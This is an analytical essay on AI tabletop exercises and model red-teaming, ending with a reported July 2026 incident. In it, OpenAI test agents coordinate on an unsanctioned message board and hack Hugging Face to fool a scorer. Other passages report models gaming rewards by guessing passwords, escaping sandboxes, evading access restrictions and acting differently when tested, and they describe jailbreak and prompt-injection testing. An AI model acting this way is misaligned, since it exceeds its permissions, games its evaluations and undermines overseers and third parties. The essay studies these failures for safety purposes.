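The largest program seems to be RAND's series of "Day After AGI" exercises. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, has no agreed definition, but it usually means AI that can do any intellectual task at least as well as a person.) According to RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare*, researchers there used earlier "The Day After" exercises to study nuclear proliferation and then attacks on computer networks.

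Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, explain how the AI version works. Ten to 16 people play the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in a crisis. A facilitator plays the national security adviser and chairs the meeting. The crisis takes place 12 to 18 months in the future, and players assume that politics and technology are otherwise much as they are today. The session then runs as follows:

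1. An expert briefs the players on the crisis and answers their questions.
2. The players discuss what it means, weigh courses of action and recommend one to the president.
3. In the second turn the crisis changes, usually for the worse, and they go through the same steps again.
4. The facilitator asks them to reconsider their first response. Some groups also work backward to what could have prevented the crisis.

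Note-takers record the discussion. RAND analysts then compare the notes from several runs and write a report on the issues that players' decisions depended on, the capabilities players wished they had, and the plans, or "playbooks," they thought someone should write in advance.

The session takes two hours and requires no preparation, so RAND can repeat it with many different groups. The designers expect the government to make most AGI policy in response to particular crises, because the technology's effects are too uncertain to legislate for beforehand. If they are right, officials have good reason to practice responding to such crises.

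By October 2025, RAND had run 52 sessions using nine scenarios, according to Rich Girven, a co-author of its earlier report on structured analytic techniques. He counted more than 1,400 player hours, or about 13 players per session. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games*, a later page about the program, reports hundreds of simulations.

### The Robot Insurgency exercise

RAND ran its Robot Insurgency scenario four times over two months, starting in spring 2025. In the first turn, a cyberattack of unknown origin has hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power plants. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the United States, and there are reports of similar attacks around the world.

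The second turn takes place a week later. Investigators have confirmed that AI agents carried out the attack on their own. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and started taking over factories. They don't communicate with anyone, and their motives are unknown.

In all four runs, players spent much of the first turn on who had done it, because their preferred response depended on the answer.

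| Suspected attacker | Response the players favored | What it meant for relations with China |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move first in places such as the Taiwan Strait | Confrontation |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | China should join |
| AI agents that nobody controls | Lock down networks everywhere before the agents spread | Rapid, close cooperation |

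The players thought these responses were mutually exclusive. The United States could hardly rush forces toward Taiwan while asking the Chinese government to help it shut down networks. But the players did find some measures that made sense whoever was to blame, such as strengthening the defenses of critical infrastructure and isolating data centers that the attackers might have compromised.

An invented example shows how much certainty about the attacker an official would need. Suppose there are only two suspects, China and a rogue AI. The right response is worth 10 points, the wrong one costs 20, and defensive measures alone are worth 3 in either case. If *p* is the probability that China did it, confronting China is the better choice only when

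10*p* − 20(1 − *p*) > 3,

which means that *p* has to be above about 77 percent. The official could act without proof, but not on a 60 percent hunch. RAND's players asked for faster attribution without settling how sure they would have to be, and an agency would need to know that before it built the capability.

It is not very surprising that players cared about attribution, since the designers withheld the attacker's identity and then listed attribution among the questions for discussion. The problem also arises in crises that don't involve AI. A report on other cyber crisis games, reposted by The Republic of Agora (2025), found that doubt about the attacker made players' responses slower and more tentative, and one player wanted to "stall for time, yet take forceful action." The conflict over China is more informative, because a government that guesses wrong about the attacker in the first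 week could alienate the country whose help it will need in the second.

The players also found practical gaps. All four groups wanted to shut down the machines most at risk, but they didn't know which machines those were or whether the government could shut them down, since it would need the cooperation of the companies that make and run them. The groups also all wanted to counterattack the AI agents, with options ranging from isolating a single data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area. All four wanted a back channel for talking to the Chinese government about rogue AI, set up before any crisis.

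Two groups could not agree on the public's role. Some players thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous robots themselves, while others feared that vigilantes would wreck machines the country needed to recover.

Only one group noticed that the agents had probably compromised the telephone and data networks that players were counting on for coordination. This is a good argument for RAND's short, repeatable format. If a quarter of all groups would think of a given problem, the chance that no group notices it is 75 percent after one run, 32 percent after four, and about 6 percent after ten.

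### Unverified claims, a virus and a national champion

In Two Moonshots, an exercise RAND ran six times, American intelligence reports that China will spend $200 billion to reach AGI within a year. An American company then announces that it has reached AGI itself and asks the government for help. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in another *Infinite Potential* report, found that players wanted a way to check both claims. Players' recommendations depended on what they already feared most. Those who worried about falling behind China wanted to speed up American work or slow China's down, while those more worried about the technology itself were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China.

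The two hours of discussion in this exercise did not resolve the disagreement, and could not reasonably have been expected to. They did show that many of the recommendations depended on whether the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage. Researchers can work on that factual question now.

The Viral Uplift scenario begins when an AI-designed virus is accidentally released and causes a pandemic, while governments and other groups race to get similar weapons. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten of these exercises, with 119 participants. Players debated whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people likely to misuse them. Of the capabilities they discussed, they gave the highest priority to better biological surveillance and early warning. In its 2008 pandemic box, the National Intelligence Council had already described the harm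 done by weak health monitoring, so the exercises mostly renewed an old recommendation. It is still sound, and would help against natural outbreaks too.

RAND's European branch took the format to Germany, the Netherlands and France, working with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian research institute. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes one session in each country, with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals use a fictional AI model called FlowGPT for large-scale cyberattacks. The players' government has funded and promoted the company that makes FlowGPT, so acting against the company means admitting a mistake and damaging a strategic asset. In the second turn, another developer releases an equally capable model that has few safeguards and that anyone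 can download and run.

The second turn is well designed because it takes away the government's leverage. A minister who planned to pressure FlowGPT's maker has to find another solution, and everyone can see which earlier proposals depended on a cooperative company. The scenario also requires fewer assumptions than a robot insurgency, since criminals already use AI and capable downloadable models already exist.

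The officials lost time debating whether they faced a national crisis or ordinary cybercrime. They wanted governments to agree in advance on when AI incidents become an emergency. Such a threshold works like an indicator, and an agency could draft one in a few weeks. The officials also had to rely on the developer's own assessment of its model, and wanted technical staff who could evaluate models independently.

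In *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit*, Cibralic, Predd and Girven (2026) use tabletop results more cautiously. They combine observations from five exercises with interviews and a literature review to work out how businesses and civil society could help manage AI risks. This seems about the right weight to give such observations, since an exercise can suggest a problem and people who know the subject can then judge whether it is real.

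### Games in which players' choices matter more

RAND writes both turns in advance, so players don't find out what their first decision would have led to. Other designers let the players' choices shape the story, which takes longer.

In Intelligence Rising, teams play governments such as the United States and China and technology companies such as OpenAI, all competing to develop AI. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that a game takes four to five hours, or about three in a shortened version. Ross Gruetzemacher, one of its creators, said his team had tried hard to make it shorter and "it just doesn't work." RAND's experience doesn't contradict him, because its two-hour format has a different purpose. Two hours is long enough to find out that a plan is missing, but too short for two rivals to sign an agreement, cheat on it and get caught.

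*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) reviews 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. The game's facilitators, who wrote the review, found that races between teams tended to be destabilizing, and that players often reached international agreements but had trouble keeping them. These patterns are plausible, but the review is weak evidence for them because only 17 of the games had a written record. The facilitators also used their own judgment to decide what players' actions led to, which may partly explain why the same patterns recur across games.

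The players were not typical either. The facilitators found groups by word of mouth, mostly among people already interested in AI, and 21 of the 43 games took place in Britain. In at least ten games, more than half the players worked in AI development or governance, and in another 15, more than half were training to do so. Such players may behave more like real decision-makers than a random sample would, but they have also read many of the same arguments about AI races and may act them out in the game.

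The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, runs a game that lasts six hours or more. Players act as governments, AI companies and the safety community, and one person plays the AI. That player draws the AI's goals at random from a set that includes some aligned with human interests and some not. Kokotajlo and colleagues say that about 25 tabletop exercises informed AI 2027. The group has since held exercises based on its scenarios. A game that unfolds much like the published story does not independently support it, because the same people's assumptions went into both.

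Two sessions of this game show that the outcome can depend heavily on what the designers assume about one government before play begins. In one, the American president was competent, very worried about AI and willing to lead an international pause, and the humans won easily. In the other, China was the competent and worried government but had less leverage over the leading companies, and the AIs won easily. Two games are too few to prove much about what would happen in the real world.

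### The Canadian workshop

On March 26, 2025, about 30 security officials, AI researchers and industry representatives met for a full day in Ottawa. The hosts were the Privy Council Office, the department that supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet, and the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a think tank. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, describes a format closer to alternative futures than to a crisis game. Participants received a background paper beforehand, then split into groups to discuss scenarios for 2030. The five basic scenarios ranged from a stall in AI progress to a superintelligence that nobody controls.

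The groups had no crisis to resolve, so they could consider slower failures, which threat models tend to neglect. The group that discussed AI just short of human level worried that people would lose the expertise to do essential work by hand. The group that discussed a stall in AI progress concluded that the spread of existing AI would still change national security completely. Participants in a RAND exercise would be unlikely to raise either point, because each RAND scenario has to be an acute crisis.

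Another group considered a superintelligence under American control and named nuclear war as the main risk, since a rival might strike before the gap in power grew too large. Participants added that the rival would only have to believe that a superintelligence existed. As in Two Moonshots, the danger could come from a claim that nobody can check. Two quite different exercises arrived at this problem, which is mild evidence that it deserves attention.

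The participants' starting assumptions are also easy to see. They found no benefits in China controlling the only superintelligence, and some called it the worst thing that could happen. Some said American control would be less dangerous because the United States was Canada's ally. They may be right, but Chinese officials given the same scenario would presumably have reached the opposite conclusion.

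Cass-Beggs and da Mota are candid in places about how likely their scenarios are. They call a stall unlikely, and in a footnote they describe reliable human control of a superintelligence as highly unrealistic on current trends, although two of the five scenarios assume it. They are less careful about costs. They advise governments to start at once both on measures that would help in nearly all the scenarios and on those that would matter only in particular ones, because the costs are "relatively modest." Their list includes citizen defense brigades and the ability to prevent anyone in the world from creating a superintelligence, but they don't estimate the cost of either.

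### How far the results can be trusted

In nearly all these exercises, the designers imagine the initial crisis before the players arrive. Players in the Robot Insurgency runs did not have to think of AI agents taking over factories, because that was in the briefing. Players mostly list what would go wrong with the response. This is useful for the last of the 9/11 Commission's four steps, working out defenses. It does little for the first, thinking of the attack, unless the designers also collect the players' own ideas about what might happen next.

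The format can even narrow people's imagination. RAND's players assume a world like the present one except for the crisis, which keeps the discussion manageable. But a real AI crisis might coincide with a recession, a disputed election or a war, and the plans players ask for would have to work under those conditions.

Who plays also affects what the results mean. The four Robot Insurgency groups had 50 players, of whom 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. In the third group, nine of the 12 players were junior analysts, while all 11 players in the fourth had government experience. So a finding from "all exercises," such as the wish for a back channel to China, holds for a group of experienced officials, but a finding from only one or two groups might not. RAND chose many of the officials because their agencies dealt with AI or because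 they had shown an interest in it, so officials who think the subject is overblown were presumably less likely to take part.

Other exercises recruit whoever is nearby. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes an AI crisis simulation held alongside a university symposium in Washington, whose audience had already chosen to attend a day-long event on emerging technology.

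Readers also depend on RAND's judgment about what players said. Its note-takers record the capabilities that players ask for and those that the discussion seems to imply, and analysts then decide which issues were most important. The analysts are probably good at this, but they work for the institute that wrote the scenario, and readers have no transcript to compare with the report. RAND also made small changes to the Robot Insurgency scenario between runs, so the four groups did not face exactly the same problem. The four RAND reports on Robot Insurgency, Two Moonshots, Viral Uplift and the European sessions cover only 23 runs in total, and an outsider can't tell how typical those are of the hundreds that RAND has held.

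None of the RAND reports estimates how likely its scenario is. Smith and colleagues justify theirs by how much harm it could do, and say it is unclear how a loss of control would come about. After two hours on a vivid crisis, players may well think it more likely than they did before, as Tetlock's experts did after imagining the breakup of Canada. A facilitator could check this by having each player write down a probability before and after the exercise.

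### Whether exercises change beliefs, plans or budgets

No published study seems to have measured whether an AI tabletop exercise changed its players' beliefs, their agencies' plans or anyone's spending. In 2024, the Intelligence Rising facilitators said a survey of the game's effects on players was forthcoming, but they do not appear to have published any results.

Measuring changes in participants' beliefs would not be hard. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of 89 people who attended an event on AI risk at Harvard. Their average estimate of the risk rose from 50.5 percent before the event to 56.9 percent after it, and the share who strongly agreed that the risk should be a global priority rose from 73 to 85 percent. The event was not a tabletop exercise, the survey had no comparison group, and a higher estimate is not necessarily a more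 accurate one. Still, the two short questionnaires produced more evidence about changed beliefs than the published reports on AI exercises contain.

Hospitals have held disaster exercises for much longer, but the evidence for them is still thin. *Hospital preparedness exercises for paediatric mass casualty incidents* (2026), a systematic review, found that training and exercises appeared to improve every aspect of preparedness. But the studies it reviewed measured different things in different ways and had a high to very high risk of bias, so they could not support firm recommendations. Hospitals face real emergencies often enough for researchers to compare staff who have practiced with staff who haven't. Researchers can't make that comparison for a rogue AI, which makes it more important to measure what they can now.

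For instance, RAND could ask agencies six months after an exercise which of the missing plans someone had started to write. To learn whether the exercise made a difference, it could invite twice as many agencies as it had room for, randomly choose half to play first, and ask all of them the same question before the rest played.

The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* argues for experimental wargames, in which researchers change one feature of the game and see how players' behavior changes. It distinguishes these from ordinary tabletop exercises, including one that the Institute for Security and Technology held on the use of AI in nuclear command systems. RAND's exercise could become an experiment of this kind. Smith and colleagues say that in future runs some players may be able to identify the attacker quickly, which would help show whether attribution is as valuable as the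 first groups believed. To test this properly, RAND could give that ability to randomly chosen groups and keep everything else the same. Hundreds of sessions would be enough for several such experiments.

### What the designers say, and who pays

The designers don't claim to predict anything. Girven says RAND's goal is preparedness, which involves identifying the decisions, capabilities and plans that a crisis would require. Smith and colleagues argue that games are useful when researchers don't yet know which factors matter or how they relate, and they present their list of capabilities as incomplete. *Rehearsing the future*, an essay in favor of tabletop exercises, argues that they build something like muscle memory, which a written strategy can't provide.

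These replies are fair for the lists of gaps. If a player points out that nobody has a list of vulnerable infrastructure, an official can check that with a few phone calls, however unlikely the scenario is. The muscle-memory argument is harder to accept for a single two-hour session, because pilots and surgeons acquire their reflexes by repeating the same procedure many times, and most people who play an AI exercise probably do so once. Girven also writes that the runs reveal how the quality of decisions changes as technology speeds up, but measuring that would require some standard for a good decision in a crisis that has never happened.

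Philanthropists pay for much of this work. RAND's center for the geopolitics of AGI uses the institute's operating income and gifts. Smith and colleagues say the funders of their report include Open Philanthropy, Good Ventures, Longview and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, all of whom have supported work on the dangers of advanced AI for years. RAND says that donors have no influence over its findings or recommendations. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit, depends on donations. Intelligence Rising has charged for about half of its games, and its players have included staff from AI companies and insurers.

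There is no sign that any of these funders has altered a result. They are more likely to influence which scenarios get written. Donors who worry about losing control of AI will tend to support people who share that worry, and those people will design exercises about it. The RAND team says it chose to emphasize loss of control in the Robot Insurgency scenario. A government that wanted a different range of crises could pay for its own exercises. It would not need a large budget, because a session takes two hours and players don't have to prepare.

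## Red-teaming AI models compared with imagining new threats

RAND's tabletop exercises are simulations, one of three kinds of red-teaming that Micah Zenko described to students on a Council on Foreign Relations call in 2016. In a simulation, the people responsible for an event talk through how it could go wrong, as New York's police commanders do with city officials before the marathon. In a vulnerability probe, testers try to break into something that others are defending. In alternative analysis, a group such as the CIA's Red Cell challenges an organization's assumptions.

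Zenko's example of a probe is a 2015 test of security checkpoints at six American airports. The Department of Homeland Security had employees who normally worked at desks try to smuggle banned weapons or explosives past the screeners. They succeeded 67 times out of 70. That result is hard to dispute, and the department could repeat the test later to see whether the screeners had improved.

But the testers carried only banned items. A similar test in the summer of 2001 would have revealed nothing about the short knives that the rules then permitted, because finding that weakness required someone to question the rules.

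The American government has used the same word for both activities. In the 2004 intelligence reform law, "red-team analysis" means looking for another reading of the evidence. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump later revoked, defined AI red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system." *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) reports that the order mentioned red-teaming eight times. When a company has red-teamed its model, it has usually done something closer to the airport test, though people who hear about it may imagine a group thinking up dangers that nobody had considered.

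### How developers probe a model

Model red-teaming means probing an existing AI model for harmful or unintended behavior, usually before release. Companies differ in the details, but in 2026 the work generally goes like this:

1. The developer chooses the harms to look for.
2. It recruits testers, who may be people, other AI models or both.
3. The testers try to make the model produce those harms.
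4. People or AI models grade the responses.
5. Engineers fix the failures and test again.

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) recommends starting from the damage a product could do and working backward to the ways someone could cause it. The paper describes the work of Microsoft's AI red team, which was set up in 2018 and had carried out more than 80 operations by October 2024. Which harms to test for depends on what the model can do and how it is used. A small model that knows little about chemistry may not need a test for help with chemical weapons. A model that summarizes patient records can do more damage than the same model helping someone write fiction.

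The choice of testers affects what they find. Feffer and colleagues studied six early red-teaming exercises, including ones on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Microsoft's Bing Chat. Crowdsourced testers had about 30 to 50 minutes per task. In two other exercises, testing lasted six or seven months before release. The testers with little time tended to return to whichever harm was easiest to produce, so they may have left the more difficult ones untested.

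Automated attackers don't face the same time limits. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours (about 80 years) on one Nvidia A100 chip to search for universal jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to help with many kinds of requests it should refuse.

Zenko's interviews suggest an objection to testing on this scale. Steve Elson, a former Navy SEAL, told him that when testers break in with more force than any plausible enemy has, the defenders give up and stop learning. Elson thought testers should start with simple attacks and work up. Bullwinkel and colleagues likewise found that basic techniques often work as well as sophisticated ones, and that real attackers prefer them. But the case for large-scale testing is stronger for AI models than for physical security, because anyone can copy a jailbreak once somebody has published it, while every commando raid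 requires commandos.

Grading a model's responses is hard because the model can respond differently to the same input. To look for gender bias in an image generator, Microsoft's testers submitted each description 50 times and labeled the pictures by hand. AI graders do well on simple questions such as whether a response contains hate speech. Bullwinkel and colleagues found them less reliable on medicine, cybersecurity and weapons, where the team had to ask specialists.

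The way testers count failures also matters. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the model's release in September, gives two quite different figures for prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read. The model resisted 99.79 percent of OpenAI's own automated attacks. Gray Swan, an outside testing company, used 1,810 attacks from its own collection and estimated an 8.5 percent chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed. (For the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, the figure was 27 percent.)

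Much of the gap comes from counting 15 attempts instead of one. If each attack had a 0.21 percent chance of success and the attempts were independent, at least one of 15 would succeed about 3 percent of the time. Gray Swan's attacks were probably also harder to resist. Both figures can be accurate, but a customer who saw only the first would trust the model too much.

One problem with retesting is that a model can learn the test. OpenAI reruns old jailbreaks to make sure its fixes still work, but it also keeps some automated attackers out of training and reserves them for testing. It wrote other tests after training had finished, including one in which an agent doing office work runs into a restriction, such as a message denying it access to a file, and should respect it. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the restriction in 64 percent of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 19 percent. The improvement is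 more convincing because the developers could not have trained the model on the test. They also deserve some credit for publishing a failure rate that is still high.

### Whether this is security theater

Feffer and colleagues conclude that when companies or officials present red-teaming as an answer to every risk, it comes close to security theater, which is protection that makes people feel safer without making them much safer. They found no agreement on what the term covers, who should do the work or what a company should report afterward. Only three of the six exercises they examined led to the publication of specific examples of harmful behavior, and none led the developer to decide against releasing the model.

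They also found that in all six cases, red-teaming revealed harmful behavior that more systematic tests seemed to have missed. The sample is small and comes from public reports and news stories, so it may overrepresent exercises that companies were willing to discuss. But the result makes sense, because a person who can follow up on an odd answer will find things that a fixed list of questions would miss.

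No release was stopped, which may have been because developers fixed the problems well enough or because they never seriously considered holding a model back. Feffer and colleagues often couldn't tell which, since developers rarely explained their fixes in detail. They also point out that employees may be reluctant to recommend blocking a release, and that outsiders who might recommend it usually can't enforce it. Some developers have since given the tests more weight. After its agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026, OpenAI began requiring its most capable models to pass alignment tests before its own staff could use them widely.

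Red-teaming regularly finds and fixes real failures, so "theater" is too harsh a word for it. The label fits better when a company announces that it has red-teamed a model without saying for what. Feffer and colleagues list questions for developers to answer, including how they identified the vulnerability they tested for and why they prioritized it over others. Outsiders could learn a good deal from the answers about what the company had left out.

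### Probing and imagining side by side

A red cell differs from a team of model testers at almost every stage of the work.

| | Model red-teaming | A red cell's work |
|---|---|---|
| What they examine | An existing model, or a product built on one | Accepted beliefs, plans and possible threats |
| Who picks the question | Usually the developer | Largely the unit itself |
| What counts as a finding | A harmful response or action | An argument that people have neglected a possibility |
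| How others can check it | Repeat the test | Examine the reasoning, or wait and see |
| What they can't see | Harms that nobody tests for or that graders don't recognize | Whether the possibility is real, and how likely it is |

(On the second row, Zenko says the CIA's unit basically decides what to work on.)

Red-teaming a model is more disciplined than imagining new threats. When a tester gets a model to give dangerous help, engineers can repeat the attempt, change the model and try again. They know what to do with the result, whereas Philip Mudd asked what he was supposed to do with the Red Cell's papers. People can also agree that a failure happened even if they disagree about how serious it is.

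This discipline mostly limits testers to looking for harms that someone has already written down. Feffer and colleagues sorted 104 research papers on red-teaming and related methods by the kind of risk they studied. All but two began with familiar harms, such as hate speech or leaks of private data. The other two treated identifying the harms as part of the task.

A red cell can ask why a harm is missing from the list, but its answer is only an argument. Suppose a red cell writes a memo warning a hospital about an AI model that recommends drug doses. In the memo's scenario, a software update changes patients' recorded weights from pounds to kilograms, the model still treats them as pounds, and nurses follow its advice because it has always been right before.

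Testers can check the first half of this story in an afternoon by changing the units in a set of made-up records. If the model catches the change every time, the memo is much less convincing. If it doesn't, the hospital has a reproducible failure that nobody had listed. The second half is about nurses, so testing it would take a trial with real staff. A probe can probably settle only part of many imagined threats.

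Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* that red-teaming began as a valuable exercise in critical thinking and has shrunk to the easier task of finding flaws in models that developers have already built. They want red teams to start at the beginning of a project, before there is anything to test, and ask whether the problem needs AI at all, what new problems a solution might create, and what the system must never do. The team would then follow the project through design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and finally retirement, when old records can still leak and staff may forget how the system used to fail.

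Zenko makes a similar point about companies in general, saying it is much harder to red-team yourself than an enemy. He cites an outside law firm's investigation of General Motors, which had sold cars with faulty ignition switches. By his account, managers told engineers to describe defects in language that played down the danger, and sent problems to one subcommittee after another. A better test of the switch would not have changed these practices, and no one at the company had the job of questioning them. Zenko admits that a red team might have missed the problem too.

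The proposal in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* covers so much of an AI project that "we red-teamed it" would tell an outsider even less than it does now. There is also no evidence yet that it works. Majumdar and colleagues don't describe a project in which questions asked at the start prevented a harm that later testing would have missed, and they concede that methods from cybersecurity may not transfer to AI. Still, several of their questions take almost no effort to ask, and a project that doesn't need AI is cheapest to cancel before anyone has built it.

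### A list of 2,100 scenarios

The audit in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, shows how long a developer's list can get. Anthropic's staff used about 2,100 scenario descriptions, most written by hand. In roughly 4,100 sessions, another AI model acted out a scenario with the model being tested, playing the users and often simulating the tools. A judge model then scored the tested model's behavior on several dozen qualities.

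Two features of the audit could help it find behavior that nobody anticipated. Some scenarios are meant to bring out behavior that is unexpected rather than harmful. The judge also scores almost every quality in every session, so a conversation about personal finance might reveal a bias in favor of Anthropic that nobody was looking for there. But the judge can score only the qualities it has been given. It was also an earlier Claude model, so it may share some blind spots with the model it was judging.

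Anthropic publishes a list of the audit's weaknesses. The audit has thin coverage of very long tasks, several AI agents working together, and languages other than English. The company also wants more scenarios in which the model can complete a task only by breaking out of its sandbox, the isolated environment it is supposed to stay in. Models sometimes suspect they are being tested and may then behave differently, which makes good results harder to interpret.

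This is an example of analytic discipline in a testing program, because it shows readers where a clean result means little. It also gives a red cell a starting point.

Anthropic then tried something closer to alternative analysis. It gave Claude Mythos 5 access to many of the company's internal discussions and to a draft of the report's alignment chapter, and asked whether the draft left out important concerns. The review called the draft accurate but noted that the published list of blind spots omitted some gaps staff had already identified, such as limited coverage of certain rare but serious behaviors. Anthropic replied that no feasible number of tests could characterize behavior that rare.

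This check takes few resources, and other developers could copy it. However, it compares a report with what employees have already said to one another. If nobody at the company has thought of a danger, the reviewer will find no discussion of it.

### Failures that were not on the list

Testers sometimes find harms they weren't looking for. During the training of Mythos 5.1, for example, Anthropic's staff were reviewing records by hand when they noticed that some practice tasks rewarded the model for destructive actions. A few tasks opened with a login screen but didn't supply a password, so the model could earn a reward by guessing one.

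The company then built a test for this behavior. All the production Claude models it tried guessed at login details in every run, and Mythos 5.1 tampered further with its environment in about 20 percent of runs. Staff audited the remaining computer-use tasks and found that around half rewarded or allowed this sort of cheating. They have removed those tasks from future training until they can fix them.

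The behavior was common enough that almost any test for it would have found it immediately. Anthropic had checked new practice tasks for loopholes, but the older models it used weren't capable enough to find some of them, and it had not rechecked the older tasks. More testing of the same kind would not have helped much; somebody had to read the records without already knowing what was wrong.

A second discovery came from an outside partner that was testing Fable 5.1 in a sandbox. In one of thousands of trials, the model found a way to read files outside the sandbox. The partner then searched its earlier results and found that Fable 5 had done the same. Anthropic considers the incident minor because the model hid nothing and changed nothing outside the test, but it acknowledges that outside evaluators, not its own tests, caught this and other recent incidents.

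If the true rate was one in 3,000, a test with 300 runs would have had only about a 10 percent chance of producing the behavior even once. A company can miss a failure because it has no test for it or because it ran the test too few times, and more computing power solves only the second problem.

Microsoft's red team deliberately looks for new kinds of harm. Bullwinkel and colleagues explain that standard safety benchmarks measure harms people already recognize, so they are little help when a model gains a new ability. The team wondered what a criminal could do with an unusually persuasive model, so it connected one to speech software and demonstrated an automated scam carried out through spoken conversation. The imagined threat became a demonstration that other people could reproduce. It showed only that such a scam was technically possible, and the team did not measure how many people would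 fall for it.

The same team has also tested how chatbots respond to people who are grieving or thinking of harming themselves. Chatbots can fail these people without any attacker being involved, and Bullwinkel and colleagues think most safety research overlooks such accidents. Identifying a new harm is not enough to test for it, because graders can't mark a response as a failure until someone has defined what a bad response looks like. The team has therefore been writing guidelines with specialists in psychology, sociology and medicine.

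These cases show that open-ended testing can find harms that aren't on the list, but they don't show how often it does. Bullwinkel and colleagues don't say how many categories of harm their team has added, and one of their five case studies is an ordinary security hole in an outdated video component.

Lists also grow after something has gone wrong. After the July incident, OpenAI wrote a test in which an agent works on an extremely hard hacking problem and could cheat by attacking part of the test system. GPT-5.6 Sol, with its usual safeguards off and its reasoning at the highest setting, mounted a substantial attack of this kind in 55.4 percent of runs, while GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI also began testing whether agents seek out and obey messages from other agents.

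OpenAI warns against reading too much into the zero result, because the test covers only one unusual situation. Also, if a model doesn't fail in *n* independent runs, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95 percent confidence. After 1,000 runs without a failure, that is 0.3 percent, or up to 3,000 failures a day if customers gave the model a million such tasks a day.

Another OpenAI test relies less on invented situations. It replays more than 54,000 real coding tasks from OpenAI employees with the new model. GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misbehavior as GPT-5.6 Sol. Real tasks contain complications that scenario writers would not think of. But employees gave these tasks to earlier models, and they will probably trust a more capable model with different work.

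### Who does a red cell's work on AI

No developer, AI institute or government agency seems to have publicly described a standing unit that does for AI what the CIA Red Cell does for foreign policy. Such a unit may exist without being publicly known, since most of the Red Cell's own work is secret. None of the few Red Cell papers that have become public is about AI.

Microsoft's AI red team comes fairly close to imagining new threats, because it helps define new harms as well as testing for known ones. But it spends most of its time on particular products, and it finds risks for the product teams to fix. Anthropic announced an alignment stress-testing team in January 2024 to look for ways the company's safety methods could fail. That team can question the company's assumptions, as a red cell does, but its stated aim is to demonstrate failures by experiment. Experiments make its findings much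 easier to check, and they also steer the team toward failures that someone can already produce in a laboratory.

A developer could get some of the benefit of a red cell at little expense by giving three or four people from outside the testing team the published list of blind spots and a share of the raw records. They would propose new tests each month. The CIA keeps analysts in the Red Cell for about two years and then returns them to their old jobs. The same rule seems sensible here, because people who write the list for long enough will start to defend it.

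The developer should run the proposed tests and keep all the results, including those from tests that find nothing. Within a year it would know how many of the group's ideas were new and how many exposed a real failure. The CIA's Red Cell would have trouble compiling such a record for most of its subjects, because nobody can rerun a war or an election to see whether a warning was right.

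## The July 2026 OpenAI agent incident as a test of what had been imagined

OpenAI wrote some of the tests described above after an incident in July 2026, when its AI agents broke into another company's systems. People had been writing for years about AI getting out of control, so the incident is a rare chance to compare what they described with a real case.

### What happened

That month OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. In the test, ExploitGym, an AI agent receives a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden string of text. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone and without open internet access. It had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure the most the models could do.

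Three outside researchers later spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' messages and written reasoning. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. Without instruction from any person, about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents got into Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and 13 and downloaded four private collections of code.

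The agents' motive was odd. By the test's creators' estimate, 30 to 40 percent of ExploitGym tasks are impossible to solve in the intended way. Within hours, agents on the board had worked out how to produce the hidden text for any task, but they had read a paper about the test and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had got the text. Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives more weight to a search for solutions, but agrees that many agents kept going after they had the answer. They gained nothing by it, because OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how they had got the text.

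The evidence on motive is weakened by the fact that the investigators' transcripts were analyzed by AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The investigators relied on these agents because they had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them far too long to read.

### Looking for earlier descriptions

Almost any event will resemble something in a large enough literature, so it helps to decide what counts as a match before looking. An earlier text matches a feature of the incident if it appeared before July 2026, described AI doing that particular thing without a person directing it, and was detailed enough for a reader to choose an indicator or a defense. The match is partial if the act is the same but the actor, setting or scale is very different. General warnings don't count. The path to a loss of control that Stix and colleagues published in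 November 2025 doesn't qualify, because almost any malfunction could be its catalyst.

The best match for the breakout is OpenAI's own system card for its o1 model, published in September 2024. It described a hacking test whose target had failed to start because of a bug. The model looked around, reached the computer that was running the test and got the answer there. OpenAI commented that when the goal proved impossible, the model gathered more resources and used them in an unexpected way. The model never reached the internet, but the company, the kind of test and the broken task were the same as in 2026.

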